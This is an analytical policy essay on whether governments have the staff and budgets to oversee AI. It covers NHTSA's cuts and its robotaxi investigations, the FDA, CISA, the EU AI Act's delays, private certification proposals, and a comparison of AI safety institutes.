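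Some repairs came sooner than the table suggests. By the time WorkSafe opened, New Zealand already had a specialist unit for high-hazard sites and had issued new rules for oil and gas drilling. New mining rules took effect the same month. To shorten the lag, a government could draft rules and keep a few specialists on staff before a disaster.

The lag matters more when the hazard is changing. Methane was as explosive in 2013 as it had been in 2010, so New Zealand could still use what it had learned from the explosion. A hazard that doubled every year would have grown more than eightfold in the 37 months before WorkSafe opened, and one that doubled every six months would have grown about seventyfold. Canadian railways' shipments of crude oil grew that fast, rising about 320-fold in the four years before Lac-Mégantic. A regulator that began hiring in 2009 and needed three years to become effective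 would have faced a very different industry by then.

Governments can also act before anyone dies. The FAA tightened its commuter rules before commuter airlines took over many of the jets' routes, and Britain founded its AI institute in 2023 without waiting for an AI disaster. But building a working regulator takes longer than opening its office. New Zealand's main safety law took effect 28 months after WorkSafe opened, and in mid-2025 the agency still had fewer than the 200 inspectors it had planned to have by 2016.

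## How existing regulators are equipped to oversee AI

Governments that want to act before an AI disaster mostly have to rely on agencies they founded for other purposes. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes brake standards and also oversees driverless taxis, while the Food and Drug Administration approves pacemakers and also reviews software that reads X-rays. If such an agency has too few people who understand AI, the cause may be years of decline, cuts since 2025, or a failure to hire them in the first place. Only a long decline would suggest that weakness in an agency's older work predicts weak oversight of AI. An agency that never had the skills would have been unprepared even without cuts.

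### Driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards for American vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Its staff grew from 675 in 2023 to 805 in fiscal 2024, according to Fortune (2025). By January 2026 it had reportedly fallen to 554, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026), which puts the 2024 peak at 790. On either count, the agency lost about 30 percent of its staff in little more than a year.

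After the first dismissals in February 2025, a NHTSA spokesman said that the previous administration had enlarged the agency by 30 percent and that it was still considerably larger than four years earlier. That was a reasonable defense when, according to Mondaq, the agency had lost only about 4 percent of its staff. But if the agency grew by 30 percent to 805 employees, it started with about 620, and it has since fallen well below that.

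The first dismissals at NHTSA removed almost half of the team that oversees autonomous vehicles, according to *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (Ionescu, 2025), a summary of reporting by The Washington Post. The law firm Foley & Lardner attributes NHTSA's staff losses in 2025 to buyouts, retirements and the firing of probationary employees. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires and are the easiest to fire because they have few legal protections. The autonomous vehicle team probably lost so many people because a team that an agency has just set up for a new technology will consist largely of recent hires.

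An untargeted staff cut can remove a regulator's capacity to deal with a new hazard before its other capacities. This risk was not visible in the 2024 headcount of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), because the agency had just grown by almost a fifth.

Department-wide cuts also fall unevenly. In July 2025 the Transportation Department was shrinking from nearly 57,000 employees to 52,862, according to Reuters figures in Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration, which employs the air traffic controllers, lost less than 5 percent of its staff. The rest of the department lost about a fifth, and NHTSA lost more than a quarter. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, but that claim depends on whether the people who evaluate driving software count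 as safety-critical.

Despite having fewer staff, NHTSA opened 28 investigations from mid-March to the end of November 2025, up from 21 in the same period of 2024, according to Sidley's *Open for Business* (2025). It had opened only one in the first two months of the new administration. Three of the 28 concerned automated driving, and NHTSA opened one of these because of a news report alone, without a crash or a complaint. Sidley is a law firm with a commercial interest in telling car companies that enforcement remains vigorous, but NHTSA publishes the investigations it opens, so the count is easy to check. Sidley notes that career officials usually start these cases and that the agency's new leaders had announced no change in how they investigate defects.

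Opening an investigation takes much less work than finishing one, and NHTSA was slow to finish them long before the cuts. It aims to complete a preliminary investigation within 120 days and a full engineering analysis within a year. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), which had already audited the defects office several times over 20 years, sampled 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed these deadlines, according to Motor1. With a third more cases opened and a quarter fewer staff, NHTSA will probably become slower still, though this will be clear only once the 2025 cases close.

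NHTSA's investigation of Waymo, a sister company of Google, shows what checking a driverless car involves. It began after many reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo filed a recall on December 10, 2025, and reported that it had finished updating the software in all affected cars on November 17. Reports of the same behavior continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA was examining whether the fix had worked, in an investigation covering nearly 2,900 robotaxis, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

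NHTSA noticed this danger and followed it up, whereas New Zealand's mining inspectors failed to do the same with the methane records at Pike River. But the case shows why the lost specialists matter. An inspector can check an ordinary recall by looking at the replaced part, but checking a software update means testing the car around many different buses, in different light and traffic. Every car in the fleet repeats any mistake that remains.

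NHTSA's rules have lagged even more than its investigations. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered it to write 22 rules, and by 2022 it had finished six, all of them late, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency has told Congress that some rules need complex technical research before it can meet the legal requirements for issuing them. Staffing also plays a part and, as at OSHA, fell much faster than funding. Congress cut NHTSA's funding for fiscal 2026 by about 8 percent, while the agency was losing 30 percent of its staff.

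Many of NHTSA's standards also assume a human driver. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that they met every applicable federal standard, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into that certification the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigators will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the car.

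NHTSA opened an inquiry quickly, on the first day, but passengers could already ride in the cars. Unlike drug companies, American car makers certify their own products, so NHTSA has to find and prove a fault after the sale, which takes more staff time for the same degree of protection.

In its report to Congress on automated driving, NHTSA (2026) lists three rulemakings from the second half of 2025. They would adapt the standards on lighting, windshield wipers and defrosters, and transmissions to cars without manual controls, but none would set a test that the driving software must pass. The agency is working toward such tests, and its researchers are developing ways to mix real and virtual objects on a test track and a device that records what happened on a trip for comparison with what the car perceived. They were also finalizing what the agency calls its "introductory" research into the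 AI techniques used in these vehicles when robotaxis were already carrying paying passengers.

The government had also been slow to find out which skills it lacked. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Transportation Department had identified many of the skills it needed to oversee automated trucks and trains. But the department had not surveyed its staff or assessed gaps in data analysis and cybersecurity, according to FreightWaves' *DOT may not be ready to take on automation safety*. NHTSA was therefore slow before the 2025 cuts and never had all the AI skills it needed, and the cuts removed many of the people it had hired to supply them.

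### Medical devices and cybersecurity

The FDA also lost AI specialists in 2025. Makers of medical AI usually need the agency's clearance before they can sell a product, and it had authorized more than a thousand AI-enabled devices by 2025. That February the government dismissed probationary staff at the agency, including device reviewers who assessed AI tools, but about a week later it began asking many of the reviewers to return.

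The FDA's authority to review products before they are sold probably explains much of this reversal. Vacancies among its reviewers delay companies' revenue, and the industry's trade association objected to the dismissals. Companies also pay fees that cover part of the cost of reviews, so firing the reviewers saved taxpayers less than it seemed. Employers have no such reason to want more OSHA inspectors. When the government announced a further cut of about 3,500 FDA jobs that spring, it promised to spare reviewers and inspectors.

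If this explanation is right, an AI regulator that had to approve models before release would gain powerful allies against cuts, while one that only inspected them afterward would not. But those allies would also press the regulator to approve products quickly, which is a weakness.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect government networks and essential services from hackers. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix vulnerable software, but it mostly advises companies. It lost roughly a third of its workforce from the beginning of 2025 to May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The administration then proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, about another quarter. Former officials and people in the industry worried that the agency could not respond well to new threats.

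Around the same time, CISA's acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" jobs. If 766 posts are a quarter of the workforce, the full workforce is about 3,000 and losing a third of it means about 1,000 departures, so 300 hires would replace less than a third of the people who left. New hires will also need time to learn the work.

CISA's losses have little to do with the state of other regulators. A source told Axios that President Trump still resented the agency's former director, Chris Krebs, for vouching for the security of the 2020 election. Unlike a government-wide resignation offer, which shrinks many agencies, a president's grudge affects only one, and nobody could have predicted it from staffing at other regulators, such as the number of labor inspectors. Bednar and Lewis's research on presidents and their agencies fits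 this case much better than any theory that weakness spreads from one regulator to another.

### Britain's existing regulators

In 2023 the British government decided not to create a single AI regulator and asked existing ones to cover AI in their own fields. It already had evidence that their readiness varied widely. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), by Aitken and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, drew on interviews and focus groups with staff from regulators of different sizes and fields. It found that regulators lacked AI knowledge and skills and had too few ways to learn from one another, and it proposed a shared hub where they could pool expertise.

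The study predates ChatGPT, and its method is better for finding out what regulators lack than for measuring how many lack it. Regulators also have a reason to tell researchers they need more resources. Still, regulators with quite different histories made the same complaint, which suggests that most had never acquired the skills. The proposed hub would build general capacity, since every agency could draw on the same specialists.

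In February 2024 the UK government offered regulators £10 million to develop their AI capabilities and asked about a dozen of them to publish plans. An equal split among twelve would give each a little over £800,000, enough to employ about eight specialists for a year if each cost £100,000. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum clearly insufficient.

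The plans showed how unequal the regulators were. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported having about 60 AI experts. It raises fees from the companies it regulates, and Parliament had recently given it large new duties over online safety. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to handle discrimination by hiring software, reported that its budget had not risen since 2016 despite inflation. Both answer to the same government and Parliament, so the difference must come mainly from specific capacity, the S in C = G + S.

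Britain's labor inspectorate, the Health and Safety Executive, was among the regulators asked for a plan because it is responsible for AI that affects safety at work. It lost about a third of its staff after 2010, and that shortage carries over to AI oversight in workplaces because the government gave it the new task. This is the situation in the last row of the small model's table, but we can infer little from it about Ofcom.

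### Europe's new law and its missing staff

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI directly. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. An AI Office in the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, large systems that can do many tasks. National authorities enforce the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants.

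The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the AI Office in 2024, and in 2025 it reported more than 125. That total includes lawyers, economists, policy officials and assistants, and the staff also write guidance and coordinate 27 countries. Only some of them can examine a model, yet the office has to be able to question the technical claims of companies whose engineers greatly outnumber its own and earn much more.

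The EU AI Act gave member states until August 2, 2025 to name their national authorities, and many missed the deadline. Germany's draft plan provided for about 100 posts, but a plan doesn't guarantee that posts will be filled on time. New Zealand's safety agency took more than a decade to reach an inspector target it had set for 2016.

National authorities also have to use the same staff for several jobs. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that they must act as guide, supervisor and enforcer while encouraging innovation. The Act as passed required each member state to have an AI sandbox, where firms can test new systems under a regulator's supervision, by August 2, 2026. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time and directly help only the firms admitted to them.

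In 2024, financial regulators in 19 of the 27 member states ran sandboxes for new financial technology, and Ahern suggests that the others may have lacked expertise, staff or money. These figures could be used for a small test of whether regulatory capacity carries over to AI. If general capacity decides how well a state handles new technology, the eight states without financial sandboxes should also be slower to set up AI ones. If they are no slower, the expertise needed to run a financial sandbox may have little to do with the expertise needed for AI. With only 27 states, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

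In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to delaying the duties on high-risk systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

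When the Commission proposed the delay in 2025, it pointed to late technical standards and to states that had not yet named their national authorities. A shortage of capacity therefore helped change the law. The delay can be sensible if governments use it to hire, because duties that nobody can explain or check mainly burden conscientious firms. But it may also remove the pressure to hire.

Gardhouse and colleagues studied how the EU's AI Act deals with AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Legislators assumed that a system's risks stay fairly stable after it goes on sale, but agents can act in ways their makers did not plan. One that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and when one causes trouble,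 it may be unclear whether the AI Office or a national authority should respond. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents requires technical expertise and spending that governments are struggling to provide.

Earlier weakening or cuts did not cause this shortage, because the AI Office and most of the national units did not yet exist. The European case therefore partly supports the simple argument against carry-over, since the labor inspectorates never had the necessary experts. But other regulators depend on the same budget offices and hiring rules that slow down a new AI authority.

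### Rebuild government or use private verifiers?

These staffing problems have led to a dispute about who should check AI companies. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, an October 2026 commentary from Federal News Network, argues that the government should start rebuilding its expertise now. The title's claim fits NHTSA and CISA fairly well, since both lost staff who deal with AI or with the attacks it makes easier.

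In advanced AI, however, the government mostly never had the expertise to rebuild. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, describes technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) found that most of the experts needed in an AI-related security crisis work outside government. It sorts these experts into eight kinds, from model testers to people who trace tampered data, so that agencies can list whom they have and whom they lack.

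Calling in outside experts could work in an emergency, but it is less suitable for routine oversight, which requires people who know a company's history and will still be there next year. Many outside experts also work for the companies the government would be investigating.

The rival proposal, in Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would draw on private expertise by having the government license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join. Those certified as meeting a high standard of care would gain protection from some lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Because the bodies would compete, Ball includes safeguards to keep the least demanding certifier from winning the most customers.

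Ball argues that a central government regulator would be unlikely to adapt quickly enough, for practical and political reasons. Governments hire slowly and pay far less than AI companies, whose salaries a private certifier could match. The thresholds in AI rules also become outdated quickly. Some rules applied only to models above a certain size or training cost, and Ball says many of these rules did not cover the later "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training at the end. He would regulate companies instead of models. He adds that only a few firms build the most advanced systems, so the law could reach them without a massive increase in government capacity.

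He does not extend the proposal to self-driving cars, which he thinks existing law can handle reasonably well. NHTSA's record supports his view of the agency's legal powers, since it could investigate Waymo and Tesla under laws that predate both companies. The record gives less reason to think the agency has the staff to use those powers.

Delegation to industry has a poor record in the cases already described, but Ball's certifiers would be separate organizations, whereas Boeing's own employees did much of the FAA's checking on the 737 MAX. New Zealand's use of private auditors for adventure tourism is a closer comparison, and the state there lacked the resources to review their work.

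Better evidence comes from an experiment on private auditors in Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) tested the state's system for auditing pollution, which required plants to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Many auditors reported plants as just under the legal limit when they were over it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution.

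Private checking can therefore work well when the firm does not choose or pay the checker and someone rechecks part of the work. Under Ball's plan, developers decide whether to join, and certifiers compete partly on cost. That gives certifiers some reason to please developers, as in Gujarat before the experiment. The government could correct this by assigning certifiers to companies and paying the certifiers from an industry levy, but fewer developers might then join.

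Under private verification, the government would still need its own experts to repeat some of the tests. Suppose, for illustration, that private bodies employ 300 testers and officials repeat one test in twenty. The government would need about 15 testers, each as skilled as the people whose work they check. The strongest argument for private verification is that hiring 15 such people is much easier than hiring 300. But a small team can quickly become too small, as happened to NHTSA's specialists in February 2025. Before the Lac-Mégantic derailment, Canada's transport ministry had only half the auditors it needed to check railways' safety systems.

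*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) questions whether AI needs special rules at all. Dickinson argues that general laws on fraud, injury and contract already cover most of what can go wrong with new technology, while technology-specific rules tend to help large incumbents and soon go out of date. NHTSA's record of six finished rules out of 22 supports his case against technology-specific rules. His approach would reduce the need for rule writers, but injured people would still have to prove what went wrong inside a complicated system, and courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, takes the opposite view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

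Ball also thinks lawsuits alone are inadequate during the transition to advanced AI, yet his plan depends on them, because developers join in exchange for protection from lawsuits. That protection makes weak oversight more harmful. If a certifier passes a careless developer and no official notices, the public loses the benefit of a proper inspection, and people harmed when a user misuses the developer's AI may also lose the right to sue the developer.

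## Staff and budgets of AI safety institutes

NHTSA, the FDA and Britain's Health and Safety Executive all took on AI in addition to their older work. Some governments have also founded AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and develop better ways to test them, usually without power to enforce rules. These institutes offer more direct evidence than the older regulators on whether past neglect carries over to new risks, because a government that has neglected its labor inspectors can still build a new institute well.

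### The US center since 2023

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, in the fall of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

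NIST, the US AI Safety Institute's parent agency, was in poor condition from the start. A 2024 Washington Post investigation found that tight budgets had left it short of staff in key technology areas and many of its buildings below acceptable standards (cited in Goldman 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Its workload had also grown. According to Lawfare, Trump put it in charge of AI technical standards in 2019, and it later took a major role in the government's semiconductor program, worth more than $50 billion.

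NIST then lost staff in early 2025, as the new administration shrank the whole federal workforce. The AI institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after the inauguration and later joined the AI company Anthropic. Lawfare found the institute's loss of capacity less surprising than NIST's, because Biden had created the institute to serve his risk-focused approach to AI. In the formula C = G + S, the cuts at NIST reduced the capacity the institute shared with other offices (G), while the change of president threatened the capacity specific to the institute (S).

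The 2025 renaming changed the center's stated purpose more than its duties. According to ExecutiveGov, the Commerce Department gave it responsibilities similar to the old institute's, such as writing guidance on AI security, working with industry on voluntary standards and testing models for risks to national security. The current mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, also includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is unusual for a safety body.

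In April 2026 the department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the center, and the White House had him removed four days later. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment, according to Goldman. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him.

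In May the center announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such arrangements, and the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to slides from NIST (2026), companies give the testers access before and after release, waive the terms of service so that the testers can try to break a model's safeguards, and receive the results in confidence. Later that month the department removed the details of the new agreements from its website without explanation (The Next Web, *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*).

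The center's position weakened further in June. An executive order of June 2 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, according to a letter by the Republican senator Budd (2026). The center already chaired a task force on national security testing that included the NSA and CISA. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. CISA, one of the agencies the government had cut most, had lost about a third of its workforce before it received the new task.

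Fall resigned in July after about three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The latest name followed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

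The center has lost leadership and influence, but none of this shows that it has lost its technical ability. Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The center had only a peripheral part in the decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, although it had apparently tested one of them days earlier. Freeman and Jacobs's idea of structural deregulation fits this case because it covers damage to an agency's leadership and reputation, which a headcount would miss.

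### Ten million dollars or 55 million

The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, while reports on 2026 funding mention $55 million. Both numbers come from the same act of Congress. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the act, which sets aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement across NIST, the center's parent institute, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through the center.

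The center has $10 million a year in regular funding. Transformer puts its total funding this year at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for agencies' technology projects. The loan may be the award for AI safety standards described in GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024).

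For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee recommends raising the center's regular funding by up to 50 percent, to $15 million. But that would only keep total funding flat once the loan runs out, and part of it would have to pay for a new grant program on the security of AI chips. The committee would also cut NIST's overall budget by $547 million, or 30 percent, and its main research account by 20 percent. The center depends on NIST for hiring, legal advice and buildings, so these cuts could make its work harder even if its own budget grows.

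### What the center stopped publishing

The center (CAISI) has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press reported that it had stopped. NIST's news page lists three assessments of Chinese models and two guidance documents since June, when administration officials reportedly told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews. One of the assessments, dated July 8, covers GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST (2026) released it on July 17, more than five weeks after the reported order. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release, and about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier.

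The center and Britain's institute also worked together to examine the hacking abilities of another Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI 2026). But the center seems to have stopped publishing part of its work on Chinese models. In its AI plan, the administration told the center to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cites reports that the center's latest evaluations leave such findings out.

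| Work of the US center | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests of American models before release | Continue, without public results |
| Assessments of Chinese models' abilities | Still public |
| Findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship | Reportedly no longer public |
| Guidance for developers and testers | Still public |

The June order may have changed less than the headlines implied. The last clear case of a published evaluation of an American model on NIST's news page is a joint test with the British institute from late 2024, when the center still had its original name. Most of what the center published afterward concerned Chinese models or testing methods, so it may have largely stopped reporting on American models well before anyone ordered it to.

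Secrecy has some justification. A detailed account of how a model can break into a power company's network would help attackers, and companies may share less if they expect publicity. But the US center cannot fine companies that ignore it, as OSHA can, so publishing a bad result is one of its few ways to put pressure on them. Budd supports the administration's security aims but asked it to let the center publish as much as possible, because outside researchers build on the findings.

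The rules of the new testing system are also secret. In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

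### A bill to write the center into law

No statute requires the center to exist, so a president can rename it, ignore it or close it. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and the House Appropriations Committee has recommended $15 million for 2027.

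The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, said $20 million was not enough. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knows the right figure. Transformer explains that a House rule currently caps such a bill at $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted the bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

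We can roughly estimate what these sums might buy by assuming that each employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits, computing and travel. That figure is plausible for a center that recently advertised a research post paying $120,579 to $195,200.

| Annual funding | Employees at $300,000 each |
|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 33 |
| $15 million (with this year's share of the loan) | 50 |
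| $20 million (the bill) | 67 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | 333 |

Competition from older regulators explains little of the lack of money. The center's $10 million is 1.6 percent of OSHA's $629 million budget, so Congress could double the center's funding without noticeably affecting any inspectorate. Even $100 million is small for a government that planned to spend hundreds of times as much on semiconductors. In the small model, competition for funds can hide a weakness that agencies share, but these sums are too small for that effect to explain much.

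Hiring may be a tighter limit than money. According to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, the center filled the research post through the ordinary federal hiring system. Only US citizens could apply, they had 25 days in December to do so, and résumés could not exceed two pages. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) attributes the shortage of AI experts to slow hiring procedures, uncompetitive pay and the low prestige of government jobs. The institute is a conservative think tank close to the Trump administration and has no obvious wish to embarrass the administration. These obstacles are part of general capacity, since OSHA recruits chemists through the same hiring system.

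A separate draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and move the center out of NIST. It would also let the center license and oversee the private bodies that audit AI companies. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. This resembles Ball's proposal for private verification, except that having an auditor would be compulsory. The center would need its own testers before it issued the first license. The draft would also override state AI laws, a step most Democrats oppose, and Transformer considers the draft almost certain to fail in this Congress.

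A statute would protect the center better than money would. It would stop a hostile administration from quietly abolishing the center, and the added security would make it easier to attract experts, though it would not have kept Burns or Fall in the job. Gailmard and Patty's model supports this, since in it officials invest in expertise only if they expect to stay.

### The British institute

Britain built its institute faster and on a larger scale than the United States did. In 2023 the government set up a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, led by a technology investor who reported to the prime minister. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Britain also dropped "safety" from the name, making it the AI Security Institute, which suggests that the American renaming was not in itself a sign of decline.

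The Associated Press puts the US center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the center's. The ratios differ because of whether they count the American loan. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, which agrees with the £66 million a year that the institute has reported.

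According to Transformer, the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the US center. The British institute probably employs around 200 people, more than half of them technical, so the US center would have fewer than about 67. If these estimates are roughly right, the British institute spends up to twice as much per employee as the US center does, presumably on computing, outside contracts and research grants as well as pay.

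The British institute's salaries are not obviously higher. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is about $190,000, almost the same as the top for the American post. The British salaries differ in how they compare with other officials' pay. At the top, about half of the salary was a special allowance for technical talent, added to the normal civil service scale. The government exempted one institute from the pay scale that all its agencies share instead of repairing the scale.

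That exemption explains how a state can have a strong new agency next to weak old ones. A government that cares enough about one agency can pay its staff more than the shared scale allows, and that agency's capacity is then little guide to the capacity of the rest of the state. Exemptions are only practical for small bodies, though. Britain can much more easily afford an allowance for a hundred or so AI researchers than for a thousand safety inspectors.

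The British institute also has more influence within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency. The institute's top post has not been entirely stable either. Transformer describes the director appointed in September 2025, a former official of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim.

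Transformer cites published safety reports on recent models as evidence that the US center is performing less well than the British institute. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the US center. This is suggestive, but the American agreements keep results confidential, so the center may have found weaknesses that the companies did not credit to it. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work and has an interest in a larger center.

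### Other countries' institutes

The British institute is unusually large, and the US center's regular budget is close to what smaller countries spend. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside an agency that promotes information technology. The institute had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government said it wanted to double that number soon and eventually match Britain's 200. South Korea placed its institute in a state electronics laboratory in November 2024 and planned for about 30 staff.

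Canada launched an institute the same month with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. Singapore gave the role to an existing university center that had S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology, perhaps US$8 million a year if spread over five years. After long hesitation, Australia announced an institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million, or about US$5 million a year if that covers four years.

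All these figures are rough. Some count only new money, and the Singaporean center also does other research. Host organizations often lend staff, offices and computers that do not appear in the institutes' budgets. The European AI Office is larger than most of these bodies but is hard to include because it both tests models and enforces a law.

### Institutes beside labor inspectorates

If weakness in existing regulators carries over to new ones, countries with few labor inspectors should tend to have small AI institutes. The table compares the two. The inspector figures for Britain, Japan and South Korea are estimates from national headcounts, and the American figure counts only workplace safety inspectors.

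| Country | Institute's yearly budget (US$) | Institute's staff | Labor inspectors per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 80–90 million | about 200 | about 0.3 |
| United States | 10–15 million | under 67 | 0.11 |
| Japan | – | 30 or more | about 0.5 |
| South Korea | – | about 30 | about 1.4 |
| Canada | about 7 million | – | – |
| Singapore | about 8 million | – | – |
| Australia | about 5 million | – | – |

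A blank means there is no comparable figure. The national inspector counts for Canada and Australia, for example, leave out most of those countries' inspectors. Only four countries have usable figures for both institute staff and inspectors.

A rank correlation needs only the order of the countries, which helps when the numbers are rough. It runs from 1, when both lists have the same order, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. South Korea has the most inspectors per worker, followed by Japan, Britain and the United States. Britain has the largest institute, but the order of the other three is uncertain because their staff numbers are so close. With n countries and a difference d between each country's two ranks, the correlation is

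1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

If the American institute is second, Japan's third and South Korea's fourth, the differences in rank are 2 for Britain, 2 for the United States, 1 for Japan and 3 for South Korea. Their squares add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. Countries with fewer labor inspectors would then tend to have larger AI institutes, the opposite of what carry-over predicts. But if South Korea's institute is second, Japan's third and the American one fourth, the correlation is +0.4. Whether the evidence seems to support or contradict carry-over therefore depends on a few dozen employees in three small offices.

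The choice of measure matters as much. Institute staff per million workers, the equivalent of inspector density, is about 6 in Britain, 1 in South Korea, somewhat less than 1 in Japan and at most 0.4 in the United States. This order produces +0.4. Raw staff numbers are probably the fairer measure, since testing a model takes the same effort in a large country as in a small one, but either is defensible.

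Even a perfect rank correlation would prove little with four countries. Four countries can be ordered in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly or be exact opposites about 8 percent of the time (2 in 24). Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, which is impossible with four countries. Chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.8, in either direction, a third of the time.

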